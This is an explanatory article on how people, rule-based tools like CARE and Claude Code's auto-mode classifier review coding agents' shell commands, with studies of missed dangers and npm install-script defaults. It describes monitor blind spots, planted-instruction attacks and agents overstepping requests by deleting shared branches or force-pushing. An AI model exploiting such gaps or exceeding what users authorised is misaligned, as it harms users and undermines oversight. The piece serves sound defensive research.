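Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor in March 2024, before it had reached most stable Linux releases. He noticed that SSH logins were taking about half a second longer and using more processor time than they should, and traced the problem to the xz library and then to its build files.

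### Is it enough to read the script first?

Reading a short script is often enough to tell what it will do. `today.sh` contains one word, and anyone who knows what `rm` does can see the difference between the two Makefiles. A harness could print files like these below the command with almost no extra work.

With a chain of scripts, reading takes longer. Suppose an agent proposes `npm run check`:

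```
package.json      "check": "make lint"
Makefile          lint: runs python3 tools/lint.py
tools/lint.py     import rules
tools/rules.py    the code that does the checking
```

The approver has to open four files to reach the code that does the work, and has to find each one the way npm, make or Python would. If they stop at `make lint`, they learn little more than the prompt showed them.

Before approving an install, the approver could download the packages with npm's `--ignore-scripts` option, which prevents install scripts from running, and then read their code. That might mean reading 80 packages, most of which have little to do with the task, and few people would do this for a single approval prompt. A model can read much faster, so the amount of code is less of an obstacle for an automated approver, as long as the harness gives it the files.

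A compiled program contains instructions for the processor and almost nothing that a person can read. The source code helps only if the approver knows that the program was compiled from it. The xz case shows that even people who compile a program themselves can get code that isn't in the public source.

According to npm's proposal, packages such as esbuild and sharp now offer ready-made programs for each operating system instead of compiling them during installation. This makes install scripts less necessary, but more of the downloaded code is then in a form the approver can't read.

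Wu and colleagues tested approvers by hiding harmful behaviour in single scripts, Makefiles, chains of scripts and compiled programs.

### Which package managers block install scripts?

npm changed its default in July 2026 with version 12, as announced in GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). The other rows in this table follow *Install script allowlists*, which dates from June 2026:

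| Package manager | What happens by default to code from dependencies |
|---|---|
| npm 12 (JavaScript) | Skips install scripts and automatic compilation until the user approves them |
| npm 11 | Runs install scripts; later releases then list the ones nobody has reviewed |
| pnpm 10 and later (JavaScript) | Blocks install scripts; version 11 also stops the install if any are unreviewed |
| Bun (JavaScript) | Blocks install scripts, except for a built-in list of well-known packages |
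| Deno (JavaScript) | Skips install scripts until the user approves them |
| Composer (PHP) | Never runs dependencies' scripts, and asks before it activates a plugin |
| pip (Python) | Wheels normally run no code, but packages built from source can |
| Cargo (Rust) | Runs build scripts and procedural macros |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | Runs code that prepares parts of a package written in C |
| Go | Compiles downloaded code but doesn't run it |
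| apt (Debian Linux) | Runs packages' scripts with full control of the machine |

The sources disagree about whether recent versions of Yarn, another JavaScript package manager, block scripts by default. npm's proposal lists them as doing so since 2020, while *Install script allowlists* describes blocking as a setting that the project must turn on. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* states that Ruby has no install-time code, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Malicious Third-Party Dependencies* (2023) includes Ruby's `gem` among the tools that can run it.

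The new default would have blocked the axios attack's script on any machine where the user hadn't approved it. Version 12 also refuses dependencies that come from git repositories or arbitrary web addresses unless the user allows them.

#### What breaks

When npm 12 skips a script, it prints a warning, and the install still succeeds. Gooding explains that the failure can come later, when a program tries to load a part that npm never compiled. In *npm v12 install scripts*, ApostropheCMS gives examples from its own website management software. If npm skips the script for `sharp`, image uploads stop working, and without the one for `better-sqlite3`, projects that use that database won't start. Chainguard's *How to Prepare for and Migrate to npm v12* also warns people who use Cypress, Playwright and Electron, which rely on install scripts.

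An agent that runs into one of these failures may well propose approving the missing script. The prompt could then show either of these commands:

```
npm install-scripts approve sharp
npm install-scripts approve --all
```

The first approves one package, and the second approves every package with an unreviewed script. By default, npm records the exact version, so the approval doesn't extend to the next release, but the user can ask npm to approve all future versions of a package. The default is stricter than Claude Code's standing rule for `npm test`, which still applies after the test script changes.

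npm can list each package waiting for approval and the command its script would run. Gooding notes that this list doesn't include what the script does, such as which files it reads or whether it contacts a server. A user asked to approve a script such as `node install.js` therefore has the same problem as one asked to approve `python3 setup.py`.

#### What still runs

npm 12 blocks the scripts of dependencies but continues to run those of the project itself, because its developers assume that the user controls them. That assumption is weaker when an agent has just cloned a stranger's project and proposes `npm install`. The list of approved packages is in the project's `package.json`, so it can arrive with the project as well. ApostropheCMS includes one in its starter kit for a good reason, to keep new projects from breaking, but the user who installs the kit hasn't reviewed those scripts.

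Blocking an install script does not stop the package's other code, which runs as soon as a program imports it. pnpm 11 offers some protection because it does not install a version until it has been public for 24 hours, which gives other people time to find a malicious release.

Many machines still have npm 11. A proposed change to WordPress puts its upgrade to npm 12 on hold and uses Node.js 24.20, which includes npm 11.19. Instead of upgrading, the developers configured npm 11.19 to reject all dependencies' install scripts. On a machine with Node.js 24.20 but without those settings, `npm install` would run the scripts. An approver can check the npm version with `npm --version`, but would also have to check the project's settings to know whether install scripts will run.

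## Can a command's effects be worked out before it runs?

The effects of an npm install depend on the npm version, the project's settings and the scripts that the install would start. The approval prompt doesn't show these, and no amount of skill lets an approver make up for the missing information. A harness can supply it by showing more files, but even complete information isn't always enough, because no method can predict the behaviour of every program. When the effects can't be predicted, an approver can only choose whether to risk approving a harmful command or rejecting a safe one.

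### One prompt, two projects

An approver who sees only the command's text cannot tell which of the two Makefiles from the previous section is dangerous. The agent proposes `make clean && make` in both projects, but only project B loses its source code and history. Wu and colleagues call a harmless case like project A a safe twin because its request and command are the same as in the dangerous case.

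The approver need not be consistent. A tired person may accept a command they would have refused in the morning, and a model can answer the same input differently on different runs. So let p be the probability that the approver blocks this command. Nothing the approver sees differs between the projects, so p is the same for both:

| | Project B (dangerous) | Project A (safe twin) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks, with probability p | Correct | Wrongly blocked |
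| Allows, with probability 1 − p | Missed danger | Correct |

If the approver blocks the command with probability p, it misses the danger with probability 1 − p and wrongly blocks the safe twin with probability p, so the two error rates always add up to 1. An approver who blocks 90% of the time misses 10% of the dangerous cases and wrongly blocks 90% of the safe ones. A coin toss gives 50% and 50%, the same total, so on such pairs an expert who reads only the text does no better than the coin. The value of p can differ between pairs, but the error rates add up to 1 within each pair, so their averages across many pairs do too.

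Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Approval Laundering*, prove a more general version. If two cases look identical to an approver but need different decisions, the approver's probabilities of deciding correctly in the two cases add up to at most 1. The sum can be lower because the approver may also be able to defer the decision, for example by asking to see the Makefile, which is often the most sensible response.

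The best value of p depends on how common the dangerous cases are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose one in 1,000 `make clean` commands is dangerous. Always allowing the command is then wrong once in 1,000 times, and always blocking it is wrong 999 times. Blocking is still the better policy if a missed danger does more harm than 999 wrong blocks. At ten seconds each, those blocks take less than three hours in total, and losing a project's history could easily do more harm than that. But a wrong block may take longer than ten seconds to sort out, and most people would turn off an approver that blocked every build.

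Reading the text is still useful for comparing different commands. `date` almost never does harm and `make clean` occasionally does, so an approver has good reason to look harder at the second. The derivation shows only that the text can't distinguish the two `make clean` cases.

### What more information can recover

The result no longer applies once the approver's input differs between the twins, for example because the harness added the Makefile to the prompt. To measure how much this kind of information helps, Zhang and colleagues compared 111 approval records with what happened when the commands ran. They sorted the effects into six classes: starting processes, changing files, changing environment settings, using the network, using containers, and calling outside tools through a protocol called MCP.

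In 40 of the 111 cases, the record left out at least one class of effect. In one, the agent asked to install the dependencies of Vite, a tool for building websites. The record showed that a process would start, but the install also ran a `postinstall` script and wrote files.

General knowledge about commands, such as the fact that package installs write files, reduced the number of incomplete records from 40 to 17. Reading the configuration files already on the machine before each run reduced it further, to 13. All 13 came from small test projects that the researchers had built or adapted. In 11 runs of real public projects, the number fell from ten to two with general knowledge, and to zero with the configuration files. The team also predicted the effects of 17 new workflows before running them. It identified exactly the right classes of effect for 13 workflows, compared with nine for predictions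 from the command alone.

That is encouraging, but the classes are very broad. Deleting `build/` and deleting `src/` both count as changing files, so even a perfect prediction of the class would be the same for projects A and B. Zhang and colleagues treat the location and severity of an effect as separate questions. An approver needs to know both to decide about `make clean`, and here can learn them by reading one line of the Makefile.

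### Rice's theorem

Even if the harness supplies every file that a command could use, no program can read them all and report correctly, for every script, whether running it would delete a file. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral thesis. If some programs have a certain property of behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can determine correctly, for every program, whether the program has that property.

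A short proof for deletion starts by assuming that the checker exists. Call it `deletes`. It only reads files, it always finishes, and it answers yes or no about any script. Someone can then write this harmless script, which at most deletes an empty file that it has just created:

```
# contrary.sh
if ./deletes contrary.sh
then echo "nothing to delete"
else touch scratch.txt && rm scratch.txt
fi
```

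The script runs the checker on itself. If the checker predicts that the script will delete a file, the script prints a message and deletes nothing. If the checker predicts that it won't, the script creates `scratch.txt` and deletes it. The checker is wrong either way, so no checker can be right about every script.

The same argument applies to effects other than deletion. If the `else` line sent a file to a server instead, the argument would rule out a perfect checker for sending files. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a script's text, such as whether it contains the letters `rm`. A simple search can establish that, but not whether the script deletes anything.

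Few people write scripts in order to contradict a checker. The difficulty also turns up in scripts that have no such purpose:

```
touch scratch.txt
./search
rm scratch.txt
```

Suppose a script runs `search` and then deletes some files. It reaches the deletion only if `search` finishes. If `search` is a long calculation that only reads and prints numbers, a checker would need to know whether the calculation ever ends. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

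A real computer has finite memory, so in principle a checker could simulate it until it stopped or returned to an earlier state, which would mean it was stuck in a loop. This is impractical, because even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states. A time limit helps more. Someone can find out whether a script deletes a file within one minute by running it for a minute on a copy of the machine, but that means running the script instead of analysing it.

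People who maintain Linux packages have met this limit in their ordinary work. *Solving package dependencies* (2008) describes a search for pairs of Debian packages that overwrite each other's files. A package can change where another package's files go, but it does so in an installation script, usually a shell script, whose exact behaviour is undecidable in general and also depends on the state of the system. Package listings showed that only 867 of about 200 million possible pairs shared a file, and a check of which packages could be installed together left 102. The researchers then tested those 102 pairs by installing them in an isolated folder, which took two and a half hours.

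### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem rules out a method for working out programs' effects that is always right, always finishes and accepts every program. A tool can lack one of these properties and still be useful. The theorem also doesn't rule out knowing what a particular command will do. Clearly, `date` with no arguments deletes nothing, provided the name refers to the usual program, and `rm scratch.txt` deletes a file if it can.

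*Rice's Theorem Meets Program Analysis* (2007), a Wellesley College lecture, names restricted systems and conservative approximations as two common solutions. A restricted system allows only programs simple enough to analyse. For example, a harness could give the agent a tool that copies one named file to one named folder, so the agent wouldn't need the shell for that job.

A conservative approximation gives a cautious answer whenever it can't be sure. Suppose a checker answers "cannot delete" only if every command in a script is on a short list of harmless ones, with no redirections or `$(...)`. For everything else it answers "may delete":

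| Script | Answer | What the script does |
|---|---|---|
| `date` | Cannot delete | Deletes nothing |
| `rm scratch.txt` | May delete | Deletes a file |
| `if false; then rm scratch.txt; fi` | May delete | Deletes nothing, because `false` always fails |
| `./search` | May delete | Depends on the program |

This checker never misses a deletion, as long as the names on its list refer to the usual programs. Its only mistakes are false alarms, such as the one in the third row. Claude Code still asks about many harmless commands because its list of read-only commands works on much the same principle.

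This kind of caution has an advantage over testing. Møller and Schwartzbach (2020) point out in *Static Program Analysis* that tests can reveal errors but can't show that there are none. A static analysis with suitable approximations can cover every way a program might run, including branches that are rarely used.

It may also help to check a specific claim about a command instead of working out everything the command does. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato distinguish finding true statements about a program from checking a given statement. They prove a version of Rice's theorem that covers both tasks, but conclude that finding statements is harder. An agent could therefore attach a claim to its command, such as "this changes only files in `build/`", for a tool to check. The tool would sometimes have to report that it couldn't decide, and the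 approver would then know which claim remained unchecked.

### Formal models of the shell

The most basic static analysis of a shell command is parsing. A parser can split the notes command into `cp` and its two arguments, but the result doesn't show what `NOTES` contains, which files match or what `cp` does with them.

To work out a command's effects before it runs, a tool needs rules for how each part of the command changes the shell's state. A complete and precise set of such rules is called a formal semantics. Writing one for the shell is harder than for most languages, partly because the POSIX standard leaves gaps. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* counts 70 relevant places where the standard uses the word "unspecified" and 17 where it uses "undefined".

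Expansion makes the rules harder to write, because expanding a word can run a command, and running that command requires more expansion. The shell also relies constantly on the operating system to start programs, open files and connect one program's output to another's input. A fully accurate model of the shell could end up including most of the operating system.

Smoosh, the shell built on this semantics, deals with the problem by having two separate modes. One makes real requests to the operating system, so people can use it as an ordinary shell. The other simulates those requests, so Smoosh can display expansion step by step without changing any files. The developers compared Smoosh with seven other shells on three sets of tests, and it followed the standard most closely on all three. They also found bugs in bash, several other shells and the standard. The model therefore describes how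 a shell should behave, but the shell a harness uses may behave differently.

A model of the shell can predict that `make clean && make` will start `make` with the argument `clean`. To predict what happens next, a tool would also need models of `make` and of every program that the Makefile starts.

#### CoLiS and the Debian scripts

The French research project CoLiS applied this kind of analysis to real scripts. According to the project description by its funder, ANR, *Correctness of Linux Scripts*, errors in installation scripts can be catastrophic because the scripts often run at crucial moments, such as during an update. *Analysing installation scenarios of Debian packages* reports that Debian has 28,814 installation scripts, nearly all in POSIX shell.

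The CoLiS researchers translated the scripts into a simpler language with a formal semantics and analysed them with symbolic execution. This method follows a script using symbols in place of values it doesn't know. Take this harmless example, in which `$1` stands for whatever argument the user gives the script:

```
if [ -d "$1/build" ]
then echo rm -r "$1/build"
else echo "nothing to clean"
fi
```

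An ordinary test would try one value, such as `/home/ana/work`. Symbolic execution replaces the value with a symbol, X, that can stand for any text, and follows both branches. If `X/build` is a folder, the script prints a command to delete it. Otherwise, it prints "nothing to clean". Because X can be empty, the analysis also covers the case where the script targets `/build` at the top of the file system. Whoever wrote Steam's deletion line overlooked this kind of case.

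Each branch in a script can double the number of paths an analyser has to check. Twenty separate `if` statements can produce about a million paths, and a loop may add more each time it repeats. An analyser can start with the parts of the script most likely to do damage, but it may then miss a problem elsewhere.

CoLiS analysed many of the Debian scripts and found bugs in current packages, but it did not try to cover everything. In *Towards the Formal Verification of Maintainer Scripts*, Treinen calls verifying all of the scripts automatically "an impossible task", partly because they run in such a rich environment.

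The project's researchers could also turn Debian's written policy for installation scripts into exact properties to check. An approval tool for a coding agent's commands usually has only the user's request to check them against, a sentence or two of ordinary language.

### CARE: score the command, then ask a model if unclear

An approval tool has to respond in a moment, so it can't wait for a formal model of every program. As a practical compromise, *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores each bash command with fixed rules and uses a language model only for unclear ones. It takes as input the command, the location of the project and the user's home folder, and enough of the file system to follow symbolic links, but not the user's request.

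CARE first rewrites the command into a standard form. It removes wrappers, so it treats `bash -c 'cp mon.md backup/'` as `cp mon.md backup/`. It also tidies quotation marks and decodes simple encodings such as Base64. It does all this in a single pass, without running anything, and keeps the original text for the later checks.

It then gathers four kinds of evidence and gives each a score between 0 and 1:

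- Syntax: a parser builds the command's syntax tree and looks for risky structures, such as text passed to another shell.
- Meaning: a dictionary gives each command name a basic level of risk, and certain options and targets raise it.
- Paths: CARE works out which files the command names and whether it reads or writes them. Reading `/etc/os-release`, which describes the Linux version, scores low. Writing to `/etc/profile`, which affects every user's shell, scores high, and so does any access to stored secrets.
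- Patterns: CARE compares the command with 139 rules, most of them based on two public catalogues of attack techniques.

A weighted sum of the four scores gives a provisional decision:

```
score = 0.3*meaning + 0.3*paths + 0.3*patterns + 0.1*syntax

below 0.15           allow
0.15 up to 0.35      unclear
0.35 or more         block
```

In one example, the command scored 0.60 for meaning and zero for everything else. The total was 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.18, which CARE treats as unclear, so it passed the command and the evidence to a model, which correctly blocked the command. If one piece of evidence is very strong, such as a write to a protected file, CARE blocks an unclear command without consulting the model. The model is instructed to block whenever it is uncertain.

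#### How well CARE works

Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 220 dangerous and 329 harmless commands. They also asked the same model to judge every command on its own. In a separate test, a coding model wrote 600 commands in response to requests for harmful actions, and the team ran whatever each approver allowed in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the commands could do no lasting damage:

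| | CARE | CARE without the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands caught | 75.91% | 75.91% | 67.27% |
| False-positive rate | 0.91% | 1.82% | 11.25% |
| F1 score | 85.64% | 84.99% | 73.09% |
| Average time per command | 2.32 ms | 0.34 ms | 45.90 ms |
| Harm in the sandbox test | 52.50% | 37.33% | 51.33% |

CARE's F1 score of 85.64% reflects 167 dangerous commands caught, 53 missed and only three harmless commands wrongly blocked. Liu and colleagues calculate that if 1% of an agent's commands were dangerous, then out of 10,000 commands CARE would catch 76 of the 100 dangerous ones and wrongly block about 90 harmless ones. More than half of its blocks would therefore be mistakes.

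The version without the model caught more dangerous commands when the team lowered the boundary between "allow" and "unclear" from 0.15 to 0.10. At the lower threshold, it caught 96.8% of the dangerous commands but also blocked 23.1% of the harmless ones.

CARE relies mostly on its dictionary of what common commands do, so parsing a command correctly helps little if the program isn't in the dictionary. In the version without the model, removing the dictionary cut the F1 score from 85% to 58%. Removing the path check cut it to 68%, and removing the syntax check cut it only to 83%.

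The model made very little difference on the main test. CARE used it on 23 of the 549 commands, and it cleared three false alarms, all harmless copies between computers. That difference is too small to be statistically significant.

In the sandbox test, adding the model to the rules made the results worse. Without any approver, 74.83% of the 600 commands ran successfully, which the researchers count as harm. The rules alone cut this to 37.33%, but with the model it was 52.50%, because the model allowed some commands that the rules had flagged. The researchers suggest this happened partly because the same model had written the commands. A different judge might do better, but nobody has tested one in CARE. The measure is also rough, since a command can succeed without doing much damage.

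CARE's false-positive rate rose to between 8% and 13% on samples from a separate pool of harmless commands, some of them chosen because they look dangerous. For example, a command that deletes old temporary files uses the same programs as one that destroys someone's work. On 300 ordinary tasks, however, CARE blocked only one command, and the agent completed 57.0% of the tasks, compared with 57.3% without an approver.

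None of the four kinds of evidence CARE uses includes the contents of a Makefile, so it gives `make clean && make` the same score in project A and project B. The derivation for twins therefore applies to CARE in full. In Wu and colleagues' tests with safe twins, 69.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm with CARE as the approver, compared with 71.6% with no approver.

### A valid command can still be harmful

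*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) reports a much higher detection rate, but for a different problem. Its verifier catches 95.8% of invalid shell commands, with a false-positive rate of 10.0%. An invalid command is one that can't run as written, for example because the agent made up an option.

The verifier checks the syntax with bash's own parser, looks for the program on the machine, and compares the options with those in the program's help text and manual. Althoubi tested it on 1,986 valid commands from a public collection of examples and 7,944 invalid ones, made by changing valid commands in four ways.

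The checks on syntax and program names caught every error of their kind, which made up half of all the invalid commands, and produced no false positives. All 198 false positives came from the check on options, because the verifier had not found some valid options in the help text. When it gave no verdict on one ambiguous kind of option, the false-positive rate fell to 7.0%, and it still caught as many errors. A check takes about 2.5 milliseconds once the verifier has processed a program's help text.

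It would be a mistake to compare the 95.8% with CARE's 75.91% and conclude that the verifier is safer:

| Command | Verifier's result | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `wc --lnies mon.md` | Invalid, because the option doesn't exist | Prints an error and changes nothing |
| `make clean && make` in project A | Valid | Deletes old build files and compiles the program |
| `make clean && make` in project B | Valid | Deletes the source code and its history |

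Of the failures in the table, the verifier rejects the only harmless one and accepts the disastrous one. Althoubi writes that the verifier can't catch a valid command with a harmful effect. The method also assumes that the agent makes mistakes but isn't malicious. Its search for programs misses aliases and functions, so the verifier can reject a command name that would work in the user's shell.

Many invalid commands would stop with an error anyway, which limits how much harm the verifier can prevent. It is more useful for saving time, though it may not save much. Althoubi tried it on only 42 commands written by a real model, and all of them were valid.

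A harness could run these checks before showing an approval prompt and send invalid commands back to the agent, so the user isn't interrupted by commands that can't work. It shouldn't mark the remaining commands as "verified", because the user could easily read that as a judgment about the commands' effects.

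## Do people and reviewing models catch dangerous commands from the text?

Unlike fixed rules, people don't treat the thousandth command of the day the same as the first, and approving an agent's commands is repetitive work in which nearly every request is harmless. In the tests so far, people missed most dangerous commands even when the danger was plain from the text, and a model that read the same text caught far more. These results don't apply to dangers that the text doesn't show.

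### 1,053 testers, one dangerous command each

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

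The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, which sends each action to a classifier instead of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode alone blocked 800 commands and the testers alone blocked six. The rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
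| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both auto mode and a tester would have stopped 943 commands, six more than auto mode stopped alone. An average tester added almost nothing as a second check for dangers this visible.

The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline looks like habituation, the tendency to pay less attention to a warning the more often it appears. Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous command was random, so some of the decline could come from differences between the people who saw it early and those who saw it late.

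With this many testers, chance alone would shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. It is harder to know how well the figure applies to ordinary work. The testers had none of their own files at stake and could reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment mattered, but people who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, in the article that announced the new default. It did not publish the commands or the rate at which testers refused harmless ones, which matters because a tester who refused every command would have scored 100%.

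The experiment measured whether testers would read and react to evidence that was already on their screens. None of them had to decode a Base64 string or guess what a Makefile contained.

### What approval rates can and can't show

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to the same article. An earlier Anthropic article put the figure at 93%. People often cite such numbers as proof that users click without reading, but they are weak evidence on their own. Suppose 1,000 prompts include one harmful command. These two users have the same approval rate:

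| | Careful user | Careless user |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless commands refused | 29 | 30 |
| Harmful command | Refused | Approved |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

If a user wanted every harmless command to run, a perfect approver would accept 99.9% of these prompts, which is higher than the actual acceptance rate. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

The company's comparison with plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they don't simply accept whatever appears on the screen. But a plan is a draft in ordinary language, and users can reject it because they prefer a different approach. They seldom have a similar reason to reject `npm test`. The difference in rejection rates shows that people engage more with plans, but not whether they would notice a dangerous step in one.

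Late in a session, testers in the experiment blocked about 5% of dangerous commands, while users in ordinary work reject 3% of all commands, most of which are presumably harmless. The tired testers may therefore have barely distinguished dangerous commands from ordinary ones, but this is only suggestive because the groups and settings differ.

Users' settings are clearer evidence that many would rather not answer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a standing rule for shell commands. Many of these rules allow an interpreter such as `python`, which can run any code the agent writes. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Better wording in the prompts would make little difference to these users because they often don't see them.

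### Careful with code, less careful with commands

Developers also report approving agent actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 64 (61%) said they often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review. The share was 67% among the other developers, a difference too small to show that careful code review makes people more careful with approvals.

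The 61% covers everyone who was often lax about at least one of seven kinds of action. The share for any single kind was lower, ranging from 21% of all respondents for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools. Reviewing code can't replace reviewing commands, because a command can upload a file without changing the code.

Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions, but the survey can't show what causes it. Developers who inspected the exact changes in a project's files were less likely to approve destructive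 commands without close review, so some review habits may carry over from file changes to commands.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. They could choose several answers about how they handle requests:

| What respondents say they do | Share |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
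| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check the named file | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

In the survey, 76.6% of respondents said they check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% when a request is unexpected. This is a sensible use of limited attention, but it relies on dangerous requests looking dangerous. The command `make clean && make` looks like an ordinary build, even in the project whose Makefile deletes the source code.

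Both surveys relied on volunteers' accounts of their own behavior. Respondents may well be less careful in practice than they say. Nearly half of those in the survey by Salerno and colleagues said they read requests carefully, but Anthropic's testers caught fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. Wu, Wermke and colleagues, who recruited online, kept only 203 of 583 submissions and removed most of the others because people had completed them implausibly fast.

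### When nobody reads the prompt, and when reading doesn't help

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports that show what can follow. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, and 205 are GitHub issues. The researchers classed 158 as confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label the full set, and then reviewed its labels.

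Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative because the command was hard to interpret or, like `python3 setup.py`, revealed too little. Some reports involved both problems.

These counts suggest that users approving prompts without reading them causes more trouble than prompts being too hard to understand, but we can't estimate the risk of either from them. Nobody files a report when a prompt works and the user refuses a bad command, and someone who approved one without reading it may not admit it. The two problems are also connected, because users lose little by switching off prompts that rarely help them decide. Zhong and colleagues conclude that excessive, uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything.

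Of the incidents and attacks with known outcomes, 40% involved data or secrets that the user could not fully recover. An approver who notices the problem a minute after approving a command may therefore be too late.

### How auto mode reviews a command

Auto mode isn't subject to fatigue, but it can make other mistakes. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, most actions never reach its classifier. Reading a file needs no model review because it changes nothing, and editing a file inside the project needs none because the user can check the edit afterwards. The classifier handles the rest, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

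It works in two stages:

1. A model gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it finds no problem, the action runs.
2. If it does flag the action, the model examines the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.

If the command is still blocked, the harness sends the agent the reason, and the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

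In both stages, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's prose, which might lead it to approve a call it should block, or tool output, which can contain hostile instructions. If text on a web page leads the agent to try to send passwords to a stranger, the classifier doesn't see the page, but it does see the tool call that would send them, which the user didn't ask for. A separate check scans the tool output and warns the agent about suspicious text.

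Suppose a user says "cancel my job", and the agent looks up the running jobs and tries to cancel job `abc123`. Because the classifier doesn't see tool output, it can't determine whether the agent found that ID in the list or made it up.

The classifier also has to decide how much a request authorises. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a git project), and the agent tried to delete branches from the shared server. Auto mode would block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

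### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

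The second stage cuts false alarms from about 850 to 40 in 10,000 harmless actions. But it also reverses some correct blocks, which more than doubles the share of overeager actions that get through.

The 17% is about nine of the 52 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude mistakes that nobody noticed.

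In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, a user said "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent proposed a force-push, which can overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier treated the vague request as permission. An inattentive person may instead approve the same command without noticing the force-push.

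Anthropic's first article said that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. The later experiment doesn't contradict this, because it compared auto mode with what ordinary testers did. An expert reviewing one important command might still do better than auto mode, though the same expert may do much worse after dozens of routine commands. Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

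Evidence from real use also favours auto mode, though less conclusively. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. However, users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how common serious harm is overall.

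An outside test of planted instructions adds little evidence about whether review catches dangerous commands. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks off, so there was little for the checks to prevent.

Anthropic had more promising results when it gave the classifier more context about the environment after testing. The miss rate on artificial attacks from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier now receives the project's current state before a git command that could discard unsaved work, and it checks whether an upload's destination is public, private or trusted before the upload starts. None of this information is in the command's text, so at least part of the improvement came from the added context. That context still doesn't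 cover every script that a command might start, and Wu, Chen and colleagues found that approvers relying on text blocked both dangerous commands and their safe counterparts.

### Do plain-language explanations help?

If people don't or can't read commands, a clear explanation might help them decide whether to approve them. The closest experiment, in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), used requests involving email, shared documents and purchasing rather than shell commands. In one case, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor `report.csv`. The file name looks harmless, but the agent has copied individual invoices into it.

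Eighty unpaid volunteers each saw one of four kinds of prompt and decided whether to approve 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The two most detailed kinds contained the same facts. One listed every event in order, while the other stated the combined consequence in a sentence or two and linked it to the events.

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
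| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People who saw the exact details approved fewer unsafe requests than those who saw only a short description, which supports showing the literal command. However, they still approved more than two in five of the unsafe requests. Adding the user's original rule and the file's history, which both come from outside the request, reduced unsafe approvals by about as much again.

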